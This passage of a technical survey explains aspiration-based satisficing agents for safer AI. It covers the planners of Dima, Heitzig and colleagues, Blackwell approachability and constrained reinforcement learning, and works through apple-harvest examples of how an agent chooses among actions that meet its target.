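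The apple-shopping robot illustrates this. From home, walking can lead to an expected 3 to 6 apples, public transport to 2 to 4, and staying at home to none. Suppose the user accepts any expected number from 2 to 3, and the robot picks walking as its free action. It shifts the interval [2, 3] upwards until it fits into [3, 6], which gives [3, 4]. If the counteracting candidate is to stay at home, with the aspiration {0}, the mixture is

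p₀ · [3, 4] + (1 − p₀) · {0} = [3p₀, 4p₀]

This has to lie inside [2, 3], so p₀ can be at most 3/4. The robot walks with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays at home.

If the candidate from below is instead public transport, walking gets probability zero. The interval [2, 3] already fits into [2, 4], so public transport gets exactly [2, 3] as its aspiration, and mixing in any amount of [3, 4] would push the upper end above 3. The free action can thus lose all its influence when the counteracting candidate happens to be suitable on its own.

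Smaller action-aspirations reduce this problem. If the robot halves the width of both intervals, walking gets [3, 3.5] and public transport gets [2.25, 2.75]. The mixture then fits into [2, 3] for any p₀ up to 1/3. If staying at home is the counteracting candidate instead, halving the width raises the limit on p₀ from 3/4 to 6/7.

Suppose the robot takes public transport with the aspiration [2.25, 2.75]. The centre, 2.5, lies a quarter of the way up the interval [2, 4]. If the robot reaches the market, the tracing map takes this point to 3.75, a quarter of the way up [3, 6], and the new state-aspiration is [3.5, 4]. If the robot misses the market, the aspiration is zero. The robot therefore aims for more apples than the user's upper limit of 3 when it reaches the market, to make up for the trips when it brings home nothing.

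In this algorithm, a satisficer's goal changes during the episode. A robot that should get at least 3 apples on average, for example, has the aspiration [3, 6]. If it again halves the interval when it chooses an action, and it takes public transport, its action-aspiration is [2.5, 4], which still extends to the highest value that public transport allows. At the market, however, its state-aspiration is [4.125, 5.625], so it can now buy two packs with probability at most 7/8. Dima and colleagues point out that such a ceiling can appear whenever the next state's interval is wider than the action's. For a single metric, the agent could trace the entire interval instead of copying it, which would keep the upper end at the maximum and make the agent behave more like a quantilizer.

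### How fast should the set shrink?

The algorithm controls the trade-off between freedom now and freedom later with a shrinking schedule, an upper limit on the size of each new action-aspiration relative to the state-aspiration. Dima and colleagues suggest

r_max(s) = (1 − 1/T(s))^(1/d)

where T(s) is the number of steps left. Since the volume of a d-dimensional set changes with the d-th power of its width, this rule multiplies the volume by 1 − 1/T. In an episode of ten steps, the factors are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on. If the set never has to shrink for other reasons, it loses a tenth of its original volume at each step and ends as a single point. The apple robot has two steps and one metric, so the schedule gives exactly the factor of ½ from the example.

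The supplement describes one run with this schedule on a five-by-five grid. The agent started in the middle and could move in four directions or stay put in each of ten steps. Each cell had two values, drawn from a normal distribution, which the agent received on entering it. The target was a square in the plane of the two metrics, which shrank smoothly to a point inside the original square. Dima and colleagues conclude that the schedule spread the agent's freedom fairly evenly over the episode and avoided drift "in this case". One run illustrates how the algorithm works but can't show how often the Total of a single episode ends up in the target set. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024) makes the Python code for these agents public.

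The agent can instead cut off whatever part of the copy sticks out of a simplex, which Dima and colleagues call clipping. For a new state-aspiration, the agent keeps the part of the copy that overlaps with the next state's simplex. For an action-aspiration, it slides the copy into the action's simplex until the copy's rear edge has entered or its centre is about to leave on the far side, and then keeps the overlap. Clipping leaves larger sets than shrinking does, so the agent has more choice in later steps.

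Clipping has the drawback of changing the set's shape. Each cut can add up to d + 1 flat sides, and the number of corners may grow very quickly. Shrinking preserves the shape, so a triangle stays a triangle throughout the episode.

### Finding the reference policies

The algorithm can't start without reference policies whose simplex overlaps with the aspiration set. The search for them begins with a feasible point x in the set and a random direction y. It works back from the end of the episode and chooses in each state the action that maximizes

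y · (Q(s, a) − x) / ‖Q(s, a) − x‖

where Q(s, a) is the expected Total after action a if the agent then follows the choices already made for later states. This fraction is the cosine of the angle between y and the arrow from x to Q(s, a), so the search prefers actions whose values lie as nearly as possible in the direction y. The next direction is the average of the directions that lead from the policies found so far back to x. The search therefore looks for a new policy on the opposite side of x from the earlier ones. It stops when x lies in the convex hull of the values found, the smallest convex set that contains them all. A linear program then selects d + 1 policies that enclose x.

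The planner finds its reference policies one at a time, each by maximizing in a chosen direction. These policies can be less extreme than those in the sketch by Heitzig and colleagues, which maximize weighted sums of the metrics. The cosine depends only on direction, so a policy whose value is close to x can score as well as one whose value is far away. But a simplex made of policies with values close to x may cover only a small part of the feasibility set, leaving the agent fewer outcomes to aim for.

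Dima and colleagues could not prove how many policies the search has to try. They tested the search on random tree-shaped environments with ten steps, two actions in each state and two possible next states for each action, which gives 4¹⁰ (about a million) endings. The Deltas were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the target was an expected Total of 5 in every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, and the average number of policies tried was always below 2d + 1.

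This benchmark is the average number of policies an undirected search needs if their values lie in random directions around x. With one metric, the first policy's value lands on one side of x, and each further policy's value has an even chance of landing on the other side, so the search needs two more policies on average, three in total. For more metrics, the figure follows from a theorem that J. G. Wendel published in 1962.

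A search that aims at the gap should need fewer attempts than one that doesn't, so the result is plausible but not very demanding. Dima and colleagues consider trees with only two actions a kind of worst case, because the policies can then deviate a lot from the intended direction. But the test was easy in another respect, because ten Deltas averaging ½ add up to 5, which put the target about where a policy that acts at random would end up, with other policies on all sides. Near the boundary of a feasibility set, few policies lie on the far side of the target, and the search could take much longer.

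Measuring disturbance in different units can also change which reference policies the search finds, because stretching one axis changes angles. Once the reference policies are fixed, the geometry of shifting, shrinking and mixing no longer depends on the units, though some safety scores still do.

### What the algorithm costs and what it guarantees

Dima and colleagues proved bounds for the work during an episode, assuming that the planner already knows the values of the reference policies. For an aspiration set with kᵥ corners and k_c flat sides, the time to choose an action grows at most in proportion to

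( kᵥ^1.5 · d^2.5 · |A| + (kᵥ · k_c)^1.5 · d ) · L

where L measures the precision of the linear programs. The other costs are easier to compare for a simplex:

| Task | Computing time grows with | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate one reference policy | the number of state–action–successor triples | standard backward calculation |
| Find enough reference policies | d, on average | conjecture with support from simulations |
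| Choose an action | d⁴ · \|A\| · L | proof |
| Compute the next state-aspiration | d³ · L | proof |
| Use clipping instead of shrinking | probably more than with shrinking | no formal analysis |

The bounds for a single step don't depend on the number of states, so most of the computation in a large environment happens before the episode starts. They are polynomial in the number of metrics only if the number of corners is too, which is true for a simplex but not for a box.

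The guarantee holds for finite, acyclic environments and for the expected Total, not for the Total of any single episode.

It also requires a correct world model. (Learning-based methods for convex targets can start without a model, but they reach the target only approximately.) Suppose public transport reaches the market in time on only half of all days, but the probability in the robot's model is 2/3. If the robot takes public transport with the aspiration [2.25, 2.75], it will aim for an expected 3.5 to 4 apples at the market. The true expected Total is then between 1.75 and 2, at or below the bottom of the user's range. The algorithm doesn't correct this error later in the episode, because it derives each new aspiration from the values in the model, not from the number of apples the robot has collected.

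## Can a target set be reached against an unknown or hostile environment?

The step-by-step planner meets its target only if its model of the world is correct. David Blackwell's 1956 paper *An Analog of the Minimax Theorem for Vector Payoffs* studies an agent that cannot predict what its environment will do next and may face an opponent who wants it to fail. The paper works out which target sets the agent can still reach if it plays many rounds and only its average payoff over all of them has to lie in the set.

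### Apples for an unpredictable household

Suppose a robot buys a apples each morning and the household eats b apples from its pantry during the day. Both numbers can be anything from 0 to 10, and the robot has to choose a before it knows b. The payoff is the vector (a, b). The household wants to buy as many apples as it eats, so the target set is the line a = b.

No single choice of a suits every b, but a robot that knew b in advance could buy that number. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) calls a target satisfiable if one policy reaches it whatever the opponent does, and response-satisfiable if an agent that knows the opponent's policy can reach it. When the payoff is a single number, the two properties coincide by John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. When the payoff is a vector, a target can be response-satisfiable without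 being satisfiable, as in this example.

The robot can still reach the target on average. It buys ten apples if it has so far bought fewer than the household has eaten, none if it has bought more, and five if the two totals are equal. Four days might go like this:

| Day | Bought | Eaten | Average bought | Average eaten | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 3.54 |
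| 2 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 3.75 | 5 | 0.88 |

After a shortfall the robot buys ten apples, and the household cannot eat more than ten, so the shortfall never grows, though it can turn into a surplus of less than ten. The same reasoning applies to a surplus, so after T days the two averages differ by at most 10/T.

### The half-space condition

Blackwell's strategy does the same in any number of dimensions. If the current average payoff is already in the target set, the agent can take any action. Otherwise, the agent finds the point p in the set closest to the average (the average's projection onto the set). It then draws a boundary through p, perpendicular to the line between p and the average. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, and it separates the set from the average. The agent picks an action whose payoff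 falls on the set's side, whatever the opponent does.

A set S is approachable if the agent can drive the distance between its average payoff and S to zero against every opponent. Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, states the theorem for closed convex sets. Such a set is approachable exactly if, for every direction u, the agent has an action x, possibly a randomized one, with

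u · r(x, b) ≤ max { u · s : s ∈ S } for every b

where r(x, b) is the payoff, averaged over the agent's own randomization. (If S extends without limit in direction u, the right-hand side is infinite and the condition holds trivially.) For the apple robot, only two directions matter. When it has bought too many apples, it needs a − b ≤ 0 for every b, and a = 0 achieves this. When it has bought too few, a = 10 does.

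The dual condition, response-satisfiability, is equivalent and often easier to check. It requires that for every randomized choice y of the opponent, there is an x for which r(x, y) lies in S. This is sufficient even though the agent never learns y in advance, because the payoff along any one direction is a single number and the minimax theorem applies. If the agent can reach a half-space containing S when it knows y, it can also do so when it doesn't. Conversely, if for some y no x puts r(x, y) in S, a flat boundary separates S from everything the agent can achieve against y, and the half-space condition fails in that direction.

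The speed of convergence takes only a few lines to derive. Let r̄ₜ be the average after t rounds, dₜ its distance from S and p its projection. Then

(t + 1)(r̄ₜ₊₁ − p) = t(r̄ₜ − p) + (rₜ₊₁ − p)

The two arrows on the right never point the same way, because the new payoff lies on the set's side of the boundary and the old average on the other. The squared length of their sum is therefore at most the sum of their squared lengths:

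(t + 1)² · dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² · dₜ² + C²

where C is the greatest possible distance between a payoff and p. Adding this up over T rounds gives a distance of at most C/√T. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, state the bound as 2L/√T, where L is the greatest length of a payoff vector. If the agent randomizes, luck adds an error of the same order. The bound can be very loose. For the apple robot it gives 2.8 after a hundred days, when the true distance is at most 0.07.

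### Proved equivalences

Blackwell's problem turns out to be closely related to regret minimization, in which a learner tries to do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan proved in 2011 that an algorithm for either problem can be converted into one for the other. Shimkin gives a more direct conversion, based on the formula

distance(r̄, S) = max { w · r̄ − h(w) : ‖w‖ ≤ 1 }

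where h(w) is the largest value of w · s in S. Any online learner can supply the directions w. If its total regret after T rounds is at most R, the average payoff is within R/T of the set. Blackwell's own strategy is a special case.

Lee and colleagues show how to turn any approachability algorithm into one for gradient equilibrium, and the reverse, with the same error rate up to a constant. A learner achieves gradient equilibrium if the slopes of the loss functions it encounters average out to zero, which helps remove a steady bias from forecasts. Earlier work had linked approachability to calibration, which means, for example, that events forecast with 90 per cent probability happen 90 per cent of the time.

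These links also mean that approachability can itself be a way to maximize, so any moderation has to come from the target set. In *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, Li, Peng and Zhu (2020) use a payoff vector that records how much better each action would have been than the current policy, and choose as the target the region where no entry is positive. An agent that steers towards this set converges to the reward-maximizing policy.

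### A mixture of maximizers

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error in an environment that is unknown but not hostile. The agent observes a vector of measurements z at every step and aims to bring the expected sum of these vectors, with later steps counting slightly less, into a convex set.

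The ApproPO algorithm treats this as a game between a player who picks a direction λ and a player who picks a policy. The direction player looks for a λ in which the results so far overshoot the set. The policy player responds with ordinary reinforcement learning, using −λ · z as the reward. The algorithm then estimates the new policy's expected measurements, adjusts λ and starts the next round. After T rounds it returns a mixed policy, under which the agent draws one of the T policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end.

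If the target set is a cone, the distance between the mixed policy's expected measurements and the set exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

Here B is the greatest length of a measurement vector, γ is the discount factor, ε₀ is how far the learned policies fall short of the best ones, and ε₁ is the error of the estimates. More rounds shrink only the first term. For other bounded convex sets, Miryoosefi and colleagues add a coordinate that turns the set into a cone, which makes the bound somewhat larger.

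ApproPO can reach a moderate target without finding a moderate policy. With the courier's target of exactly (4, 3) and no discounting, each reward −λ · z is highest at a corner of the courier's triangle, apart from ties, so ApproPO collects only the three policies that repeat the same action on both days. It therefore approaches the mixture in which a quarter of episodes consist of two rushed days, and nothing in the algorithm directs it toward the steadier plans with the same expected Total.

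Miryoosefi and colleagues also describe a weaker version that is enough for reaching the set. If some policy can reach the set, then for every direction λ there is a policy with a reward of at least zero, and the learner can stop as soon as it finds one. It then acts as a satisficer in each direction. The policies in the mixture no longer have to be extreme, but they still can be.

They tested this version on a small grid where a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and one move in twenty is random. The rover had to keep the discounted probability of hitting a rock below 0.2 and its reward above −0.17. Over 25 runs, ApproPO met both conditions after about 8,000 steps, roughly as fast as RCPO, an established method that maximizes reward under limits. ApproPO could also make the rover spread its visits fairly evenly over part of the grid, a condition that RCPO cannot express.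 The reward target was not very demanding, since they set it slightly below what RCPO had achieved. Their measurements cover the mixture as a whole, so they don't show how extreme its individual policies were.

Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate learning from steering. The agent first explores without any target until it has a good model of the environment, and then computes a policy for each direction from the model. To get within ε of the smallest achievable distance, it needs a number of episodes of the order of

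min(d, S) · H⁴ · S · A / ε²

where d is the number of metrics, S the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. (The formula leaves out logarithms and a term that matters less when ε is small.) Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, but extra metrics stop adding to the cost once they outnumber the states. The steering itself adds only about H²/ε² episodes. The result is again an equal mixture of policies that each nearly maximize some direction, so a good model does not make the components more moderate. The planner for known environments also computes such policies, but it uses them only to map what is feasible.

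### Opponents who can change the state

In Blackwell's game every round starts afresh, but Yu and colleagues study vector-valued Markov games, where an episode has many steps and both players' actions affect the payoffs and the next state. After each episode their agent compares the average result so far with the target set and chooses a direction, which reduces the vector game to an ordinary one. The agent solves this game for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating, and plays its own policy from that pair. Its estimates favour actions it has rarely tried, so it learns the unknown transition probabilities as it plays.

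The average over many episodes approaches the set, whatever policies the opponent uses. If the set is not approachable but expanding it by δ would make it so, the average still gets to within about δ of the original set. Miryoosefi and Jin extend their method to the same games, but their agent first has to explore by playing both sides itself, which is hardly possible when the opponent is a natural process such as the weather.

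Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2025), in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, treat the weather as an opponent. In their example, a building's controller must balance comfort, humidity and energy use on average over an infinite run. Earlier methods changed direction whenever the system returned to one particular state, but an exact combination of temperature and humidity practically never recurs. The new method instead changes direction when the system returns to a chosen region after a minimum number of steps. Misra and colleagues prove that the long-run distance from the target set is no greater than the amount per step by which the controller keeps missing Blackwell's condition. Learning errors contribute to this amount, so it need not fall to zero.

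The proof assumes that the system always drifts back to the region, whichever allowed policy the controller follows and whatever the weather. This allows for a building getting too cold, since it can warm up again, but rules out permanent damage such as the building burning down. Yu and colleagues' games also rule out lasting damage, because every episode begins in the same state.

### When the agent can only approximate

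Steering requires the agent to solve an optimization problem in every round, and for some action sets, such as all round trips through a large network, no fast exact method is known. Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, ask what an agent can guarantee if it only has an approximate method, which finds actions whose loss is at most α times the minimum. In their simple example, the agent should choose 1 from the interval between 1 and α, but the approximate method always returns α, so the agent never gets closer to its target.

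They can guarantee, at the usual rate of 1/√T, an average that is at most α times some acceptable vector in every component. This suits costs, where less is always better, but not a target with a lower limit. If a user wants ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros and α is 1.5, the guarantee allows anything up to fifteen pieces and fifteen euros, including no fruit at all.

The connection to language models is looser still. Developers often train these models on human judgements of their answers, and some researchers score each answer on several criteria, such as helpfulness and safety. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) surveys proposals that treat this as a game with vector payoffs, but calls the link to deployed systems "structural" rather than an identity. Developers do not generally build their training pipelines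 as approachability algorithms. Neural networks trained with approximate value estimates also violate the theorem's conditions, and the target in these proposals, the Pareto front of the scores, need not be convex. A target on the Pareto front also differs from a moderate aspiration set because it lies on the boundary of the feasible set.

### Good days that make up for bad ones

An agent that should average ten apples a day can alternate between 0 and 20. Its average is then exactly ten after every second day, although no single day's total is close to ten. The planner of Dima and colleagues could not follow this schedule, because the expected Total of each episode would be either 0 or 20. It could toss a fair coin between 0 and 20 every morning, which makes the expected Total ten, but the household would still get either 0 or 20 apples each day. ApproPO's mixed policy also meets its target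 in expectation within each episode, up to the errors in its bound. Only the methods for hostile environments rely on later episodes to make up for earlier ones.

Compensation across episodes creates two problems. The first is that an agent with a good record can behave badly and still meet its target. Suppose the courier's average disturbance must not exceed 3 per episode. After a hundred careful episodes with a disturbance of 2 each, it can rush on both days of each of the next twenty episodes, causing a disturbance of 8 per episode, and end up with an average of exactly 3. Blackwell's strategy permits this because it allows any action while the average is inside the set. The agent could use a safety criterion to choose milder actions, but the target doesn't require it.

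Conversely, an agent with a bad record may have to go to the opposite extreme to bring its average back to the target. If a heating system breaks down and leaves a flat at 5 degrees for a week, a week at 35 degrees brings the average back to 20. Such compensation is harmless if a store evens out the differences, as a pantry does with apples, but it makes things worse if each deviation does its own damage, as when a patient gets no medicine one day and a double dose the next.

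Judging performance over shorter periods would reduce both problems. For gradient equilibrium, Lee and colleagues derive error bounds that hold over every stretch of rounds, not only those that start at the first round. A similar bound for target sets would prevent a careful first year from offsetting a reckless second one, though it would probably constrain single days very little.

A more direct remedy is to add the size of each day's deviation as a metric and set an upper limit on its average, so that deviations in opposite directions no longer cancel. The schedule of 0 and 20 apples has an average deviation of 10, so a limit of 2 would exclude it.

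Against a hostile environment, however, the agent may be unable to keep such a limit. Suppose the household in the apple game tosses a coin each day between eating nothing and eating ten apples. Whatever number a the robot buys, the expected difference between apples bought and apples eaten is

½ · a + ½ · (10 − a) = 5

By the dual condition, no limit below 5 is approachable. The robot can match the household's average consumption, but to come closer on individual days it would have to predict or control how much the household eats.

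## How does the agent choose among the actions that meet the target?

An agent facing an unpredictable opponent may need all its freedom to choose actions just to stay close to its target. A planner with a correct model usually has some freedom left over after meeting its target, which Heitzig measures by counting dimensions.

Suppose an agent has seven days to collect fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, which gives it thirteen actions, from −6 to 6. Its stock starts at zero and may fall below zero. Each state consists of the day and the stock that morning. The number of possible stocks grows by 12 each day, from 1 on the first morning to 73 on the seventh, so there are 259 states. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The thirteen probabilities in a state must add up to 1, so only twelve are free, and the space of policies has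 259 × 12 = 3,108 dimensions.

An agent that maximizes the number of apples it harvests has to harvest six every day. It has no choice in any state it reaches, so only one occupancy measure is open to it, a single point with zero dimensions. An agent that needs an expected Total of exactly 14 has to satisfy one equation, which removes one dimension and leaves 3,107. The set of policies that satisfy it still has measure zero, just as a plane has no volume. If the agent may aim for any expected Total from 13 to 15, the set of acceptable policies has all 3,108 dimensions and a positive volume.

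Heitzig recommends intervals over exact targets partly for safety, arguing that hitting an exact value requires a very precise policy and that such special policies are potentially dangerous. This seems doubtful. Harvesting two apples a day for a week yields exactly fourteen and is about as harmless as a plan can be. An interval from 13.999 to 14.001 has full dimension but gives the agent hardly any more practical freedom than the exact target.

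The agent would have even more freedom if it had only an incentive to bring the expected Total close to 14, instead of a hard constraint. Heitzig thinks this might be acceptable for some tasks, and compares the decision to a statistician's choice between the estimator with the smallest typical error and an unbiased one, which is guaranteed to equal the true value on average.

Dima and colleagues suggest three kinds of criteria for choosing among the actions that meet the target. An agent with an imperfect world model could prefer actions that teach it about the world. An agent could also try to perform the task better, for example with less variance, or to avoid harm unrelated to the task. Many of these criteria come in a myopic version, which uses only quantities the planner already has at the current step, and a farsighted version, which takes the agent's later actions into account.

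### Fourteen apples and three myopic scores

Heitzig uses the apple task to test whether simple scores can keep an agent away from extreme actions. The agent uses the basic algorithm for a single metric with an exact target. For each action, the algorithm considers the values the agent can still reach afterward and sets the action's aspiration to the one closest to the state-aspiration. It then mixes a lower candidate with an upper one, or takes a single candidate with certainty if it meets the state-aspiration exactly.

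The word "closest" matters because an agent that instead gave each action an aspiration in the middle of what that action allows could miss a target it could easily meet. Suppose an agent should buy one apple in two days and can buy at most one a day. With middle aspirations, it would toss a coin each day to decide whether to buy one, so it would end up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter.

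On the first day of the harvest, all thirteen actions leave fourteen apples within reach. Even if the agent eats six, it can still finish the week with 30. All thirteen actions therefore meet the target, and the agent chooses among them using only the secondary score.

One candidate for this score is the extremity of the aspiration:

SEA(s, a) = 4 · (λ − ½)²

Here λ is the position of the action's aspiration within that action's feasibility interval, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The score is 0 in the middle of the interval and 1 at either end. The hope is that an agent with aspirations near the middle will also act moderately.

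If the agent harvests a apples on the first day, it can finish with anything from a − 36 to a + 36. The middle of this interval is a, so the best action is the one with a closest to 14, which is to harvest six. On the second day the agent needs eight more apples and again harvests six. The score was meant to prevent extreme actions, but it has led the agent to take the most extreme one twice. On the third day the agent harvests the last two apples and then does nothing for the rest of the week.

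Heitzig next tries the extremity of the Delta, which is lowest when the agent neither harvests nor eats and rises with the square of the day's change. An agent that minimizes this score does nothing for four days. On the fifth day, doing nothing would leave at most twelve apples within reach. The agent still selects doing nothing as its lower candidate, but its upper candidate is a harvest of two, the smallest that keeps fourteen within reach. The upper candidate meets the aspiration exactly, so the agent takes it with certainty. It then has to harvest six apples on each of the last two days.

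Adding the two scores helps only a little. If r is the number of apples still missing and a is the number harvested that day, the agent now minimizes (r − a)² + a². On the first day, six apples give 64 + 36 = 100 and five give 81 + 25 = 106, so the agent starts with the maximum again. It harvests four, two and one over the next three days, which leaves one apple missing. Harvesting one and harvesting none then have the same score, so the agent chooses between them at random each day until it has the apple or reaches the last day.

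| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Extremity of the aspiration | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of the Delta | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of both, with equal weight per squared apple | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple on one of the last three days |

None of these agents harvests two apples every day, although that plan would avoid all large changes. Heitzig attributes this failure to the scores evaluating only one step at a time. The extremity of the Delta covers only today's change, so it never penalizes postponing work. The extremity of the aspiration depends on how far the remaining task is from the middle of what is possible, and the agent can reduce that distance fastest by doing as much as it can today.

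The middle of the range of possible totals also depends on options the agent never uses. Suppose the agent can no longer eat apples and can only harvest between zero and six a day. After harvesting a on the first day, it can finish with anything from a to a + 36, so the midpoint is a + 18. The target of fourteen is below this midpoint for every action, so the best first action is to harvest nothing. The agent's harvests become 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The first two days, which were the original agent's busiest, are now the least busy, even though the original agent never ate apples.

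The sum of the two scores is just as sensitive to scaling. If a squared apple counts equally in both scores, the agent starts by harvesting six. The designer could instead scale each score to run from 0 to 1 by dividing the distance from the middle by half the width of the interval (36 apples on the first day) and the daily change by the limit of six. The daily change then counts 36 times as much on the first day, and its relative weight falls over the week. This agent does nothing on the first day, then harvests 1, 1, 1 and 2 apples, and finishes with four and five in either order. It never takes the maximum, but the two scores give the designer no reason to prefer this scaling to the other.

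### Looking ahead

A farsighted score adds what will happen later to what happens now. In the apple task, the agent could minimize the sum of the squared daily changes over the whole week. If it harvests two apples on the first day and spreads the remaining twelve evenly over six days, the sum is 28. If it starts with an idle day, the lowest possible sum is 34, and if it starts with six apples, the lowest is 48. The agent therefore harvests two, and the same calculation leads it to harvest two on each later day.

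The agent cannot rate today's action correctly without knowing how it will choose on later days. The figures above hold if it spreads the work evenly from the second day on. If it instead puts off the work as long as possible, a first harvest of two leads to two days of six apples at the end of the week and a sum of 76, the same as a first harvest of six. The best first harvest then becomes four, with a sum of 68.

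If g(s, a, s′) is the contribution of a single step, a farsighted score G has the form

G(s, a, Eₐ) = Σₛ′ T(s, a)(s′) · [ g(s, a, s′) + the average of G(s′, a′, Eₐ′) over the agent's next choice ]

The planner computes it backwards from the end of the episode, like an ordinary value function. But the agent's next choice depends on its state-aspiration as well as its state, so the planner has to do the calculation for every aspiration that might come up in a state. For each of these, it needs the full action probabilities, not just one sampled action.

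Some scores depend on the probabilities that the agent is about to choose. Dima and colleagues consider measuring how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from humans doing similar tasks. This departure depends on the probability of taking the current action, which is unknown until the agent has finished choosing. They therefore insert a guess, for example 1/(d + 2), which would be right if all d + 2 candidates were equally likely.

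Some farsighted scores don't depend on what the agent intends to do. For example, the disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings, so the planner computes it for a hypothetical policy that tries to make them unpredictable. Dima and colleagues expect that a learning agent would need an additional round of learning for farsighted scores. For scores based on information theory, it would also need to learn the transition probabilities.

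### Drawing actions instead of taking the best one

So far, the apple-picking agents have used hard selection, meaning they always take the action with the lowest score. Heitzig advises against this, even for criteria that look harmless, and so do Dima and colleagues.

Heitzig's example of such a criterion is the deviation of the aspiration, which is the squared difference between an action's aspiration and the state-aspiration, divided by the squared width of the state's feasibility interval. Keeping the deviation small should limit how much the Total varies. Many actions often have a deviation of zero, as all thirteen do on the first day of the harvest, so an agent that minimizes it can still choose among them. Near the end of an episode, however, perhaps only one action can make up exactly for earlier deviations, and the agent would then have to take that action regardless of any other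 safety criterion.

Heitzig also objects that hard selection removes randomness, which many members of the team believe makes an agent safer when it is present. He presents this belief as an intuition, not a result. Dima and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Their argument depends on harmful actions being rare among those that meet the target.

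Under soft selection, the agent draws an action at random but favours good scores. The usual form is the softmin rule:

probability of a ∝ exp(−β · L(a))

L(a) is the loss, where lower is better. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches hard selection. Dima and colleagues apply the rule separately to each set the agent draws a candidate from, so that the mixture can still meet the aspiration.

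β only partly controls what the agent does, because the mixing step can give little or no probability to a candidate with an excellent score. This makes no difference on the first day of the apple task, since every action fits the target equally well.

The same β can be mild for one loss and severe for another. Suppose a loss is the squared amount of money spent, and the designer switches from euros to cents. Every loss becomes 10,000 times as large, and a nearly random agent may turn into one that almost always takes the cheapest action. Heitzig therefore suggests setting β automatically in each state:

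β = η / (highest loss − lowest loss)

The most likely action is then always e^η times as likely as the least likely one. A ratio of ten requires an η of about 2.3. If the agent applies this to the extremity of the Delta on the first day of the harvest, it does nothing with a probability of about 15 per cent and takes one of the two extreme actions, harvesting six or eating six, with a combined probability of 3 per cent. With a ratio of a thousand, these probabilities are 25 per cent and 0.05 per cent.

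The fixed ratio makes the units irrelevant, but it also discards information about how much is at stake. The best action is ten times as likely as the worst, whether the worst is slightly untidy or catastrophic. Suppose twelve actions are harmless and one is disastrous. The agent draws the disastrous one with a probability of 0.8 per cent, and the chance of drawing it at least once in seven days is almost 6 per cent. A very bad action can also weaken the agent's preference among the others. If the losses run from 0 to 1 and the designer adds an action with a loss of 10, β falls to a tenth of its value. The action with a loss of 0 is then only 1.26 times as likely as the one with a loss of 1, instead of ten times.

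### Combining several scores

A designer concerned about several kinds of harm needs a way to combine their scores. Dima and colleagues put a weighted sum into the softmin rule. The published code of SatisfIA similarly uses a loss in which each term has a coefficient that the user can adjust. The terms can include the variance of the Total, the extremity of the aspiration, the randomness of the policy, its distance from a reference policy, the agent's power (measured by the squared width of the interval of Totals it can still reach), other scores the user supplies, and random noise.

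A weighted sum lets an action make up for a score on one criterion, however bad, with good enough scores on the others. It also requires a common scale. Scaling every loss to the range from 0 to 1 provides one, but choosing the range is also a choice of weights, as the two versions of the apple sum show.

Heitzig's proposal for limiting trade-offs comes from economics, where CES functions (for "constant elasticity of substitution") describe how easily one input to production, such as labour, can replace another, such as machinery. If Lᵢ are the individual losses, each between 0 and 1, and the weights bᵢ add up to 1, the combined loss is

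L = 1 − ( Σᵢ bᵢ · (1 − Lᵢ)^ρ )^(1/ρ)

The amounts 1 − Lᵢ are the inputs, and ρ determines how well one kind of safety can replace another. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and one action has losses of 0 and 0.8 while a second has losses of 0.5 and 0.5.

| ρ | Combined loss for (0, 0.8) | Combined loss for (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| towards −∞ | 0.80 | 0.50 |

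With ρ = 1, the function is a weighted average and the lopsided action has the lower loss, but with ρ = −1 the balanced action has the lower loss. As ρ goes to −∞, the combined loss approaches the largest individual loss and the weights stop mattering. This prevents all trade-offs, but it also means that reducing the smaller losses doesn't improve an action's score. For example, an action with losses of 0.5 and 0 counts as no better than one with losses of 0.5 and 0.5.

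For negative ρ, an action with a loss of 1 on any single criterion gets a combined loss of 1, however good it is otherwise. This works like a veto, which makes sense if a loss of 1 stands for a real disaster. But if the designer has scaled the losses so that the worst available action always gets 1, the veto also applies to actions that are merely the least good of several harmless ones.

The agent can also filter its options by one criterion after another. In Heitzig's version, it keeps the actions whose first loss is in the lowest tenth of the range, repeats this with the second loss, and chooses among the remaining actions with a softmin rule on the last loss. The agent would have to filter the candidates on each side of the target separately, because a joint filter might leave none on one side. Unlike the softmin rule, filtering excludes some actions completely, and it doesn't require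 the losses to share a common scale. But if all the actions are bad, the filter still keeps the least bad ones.

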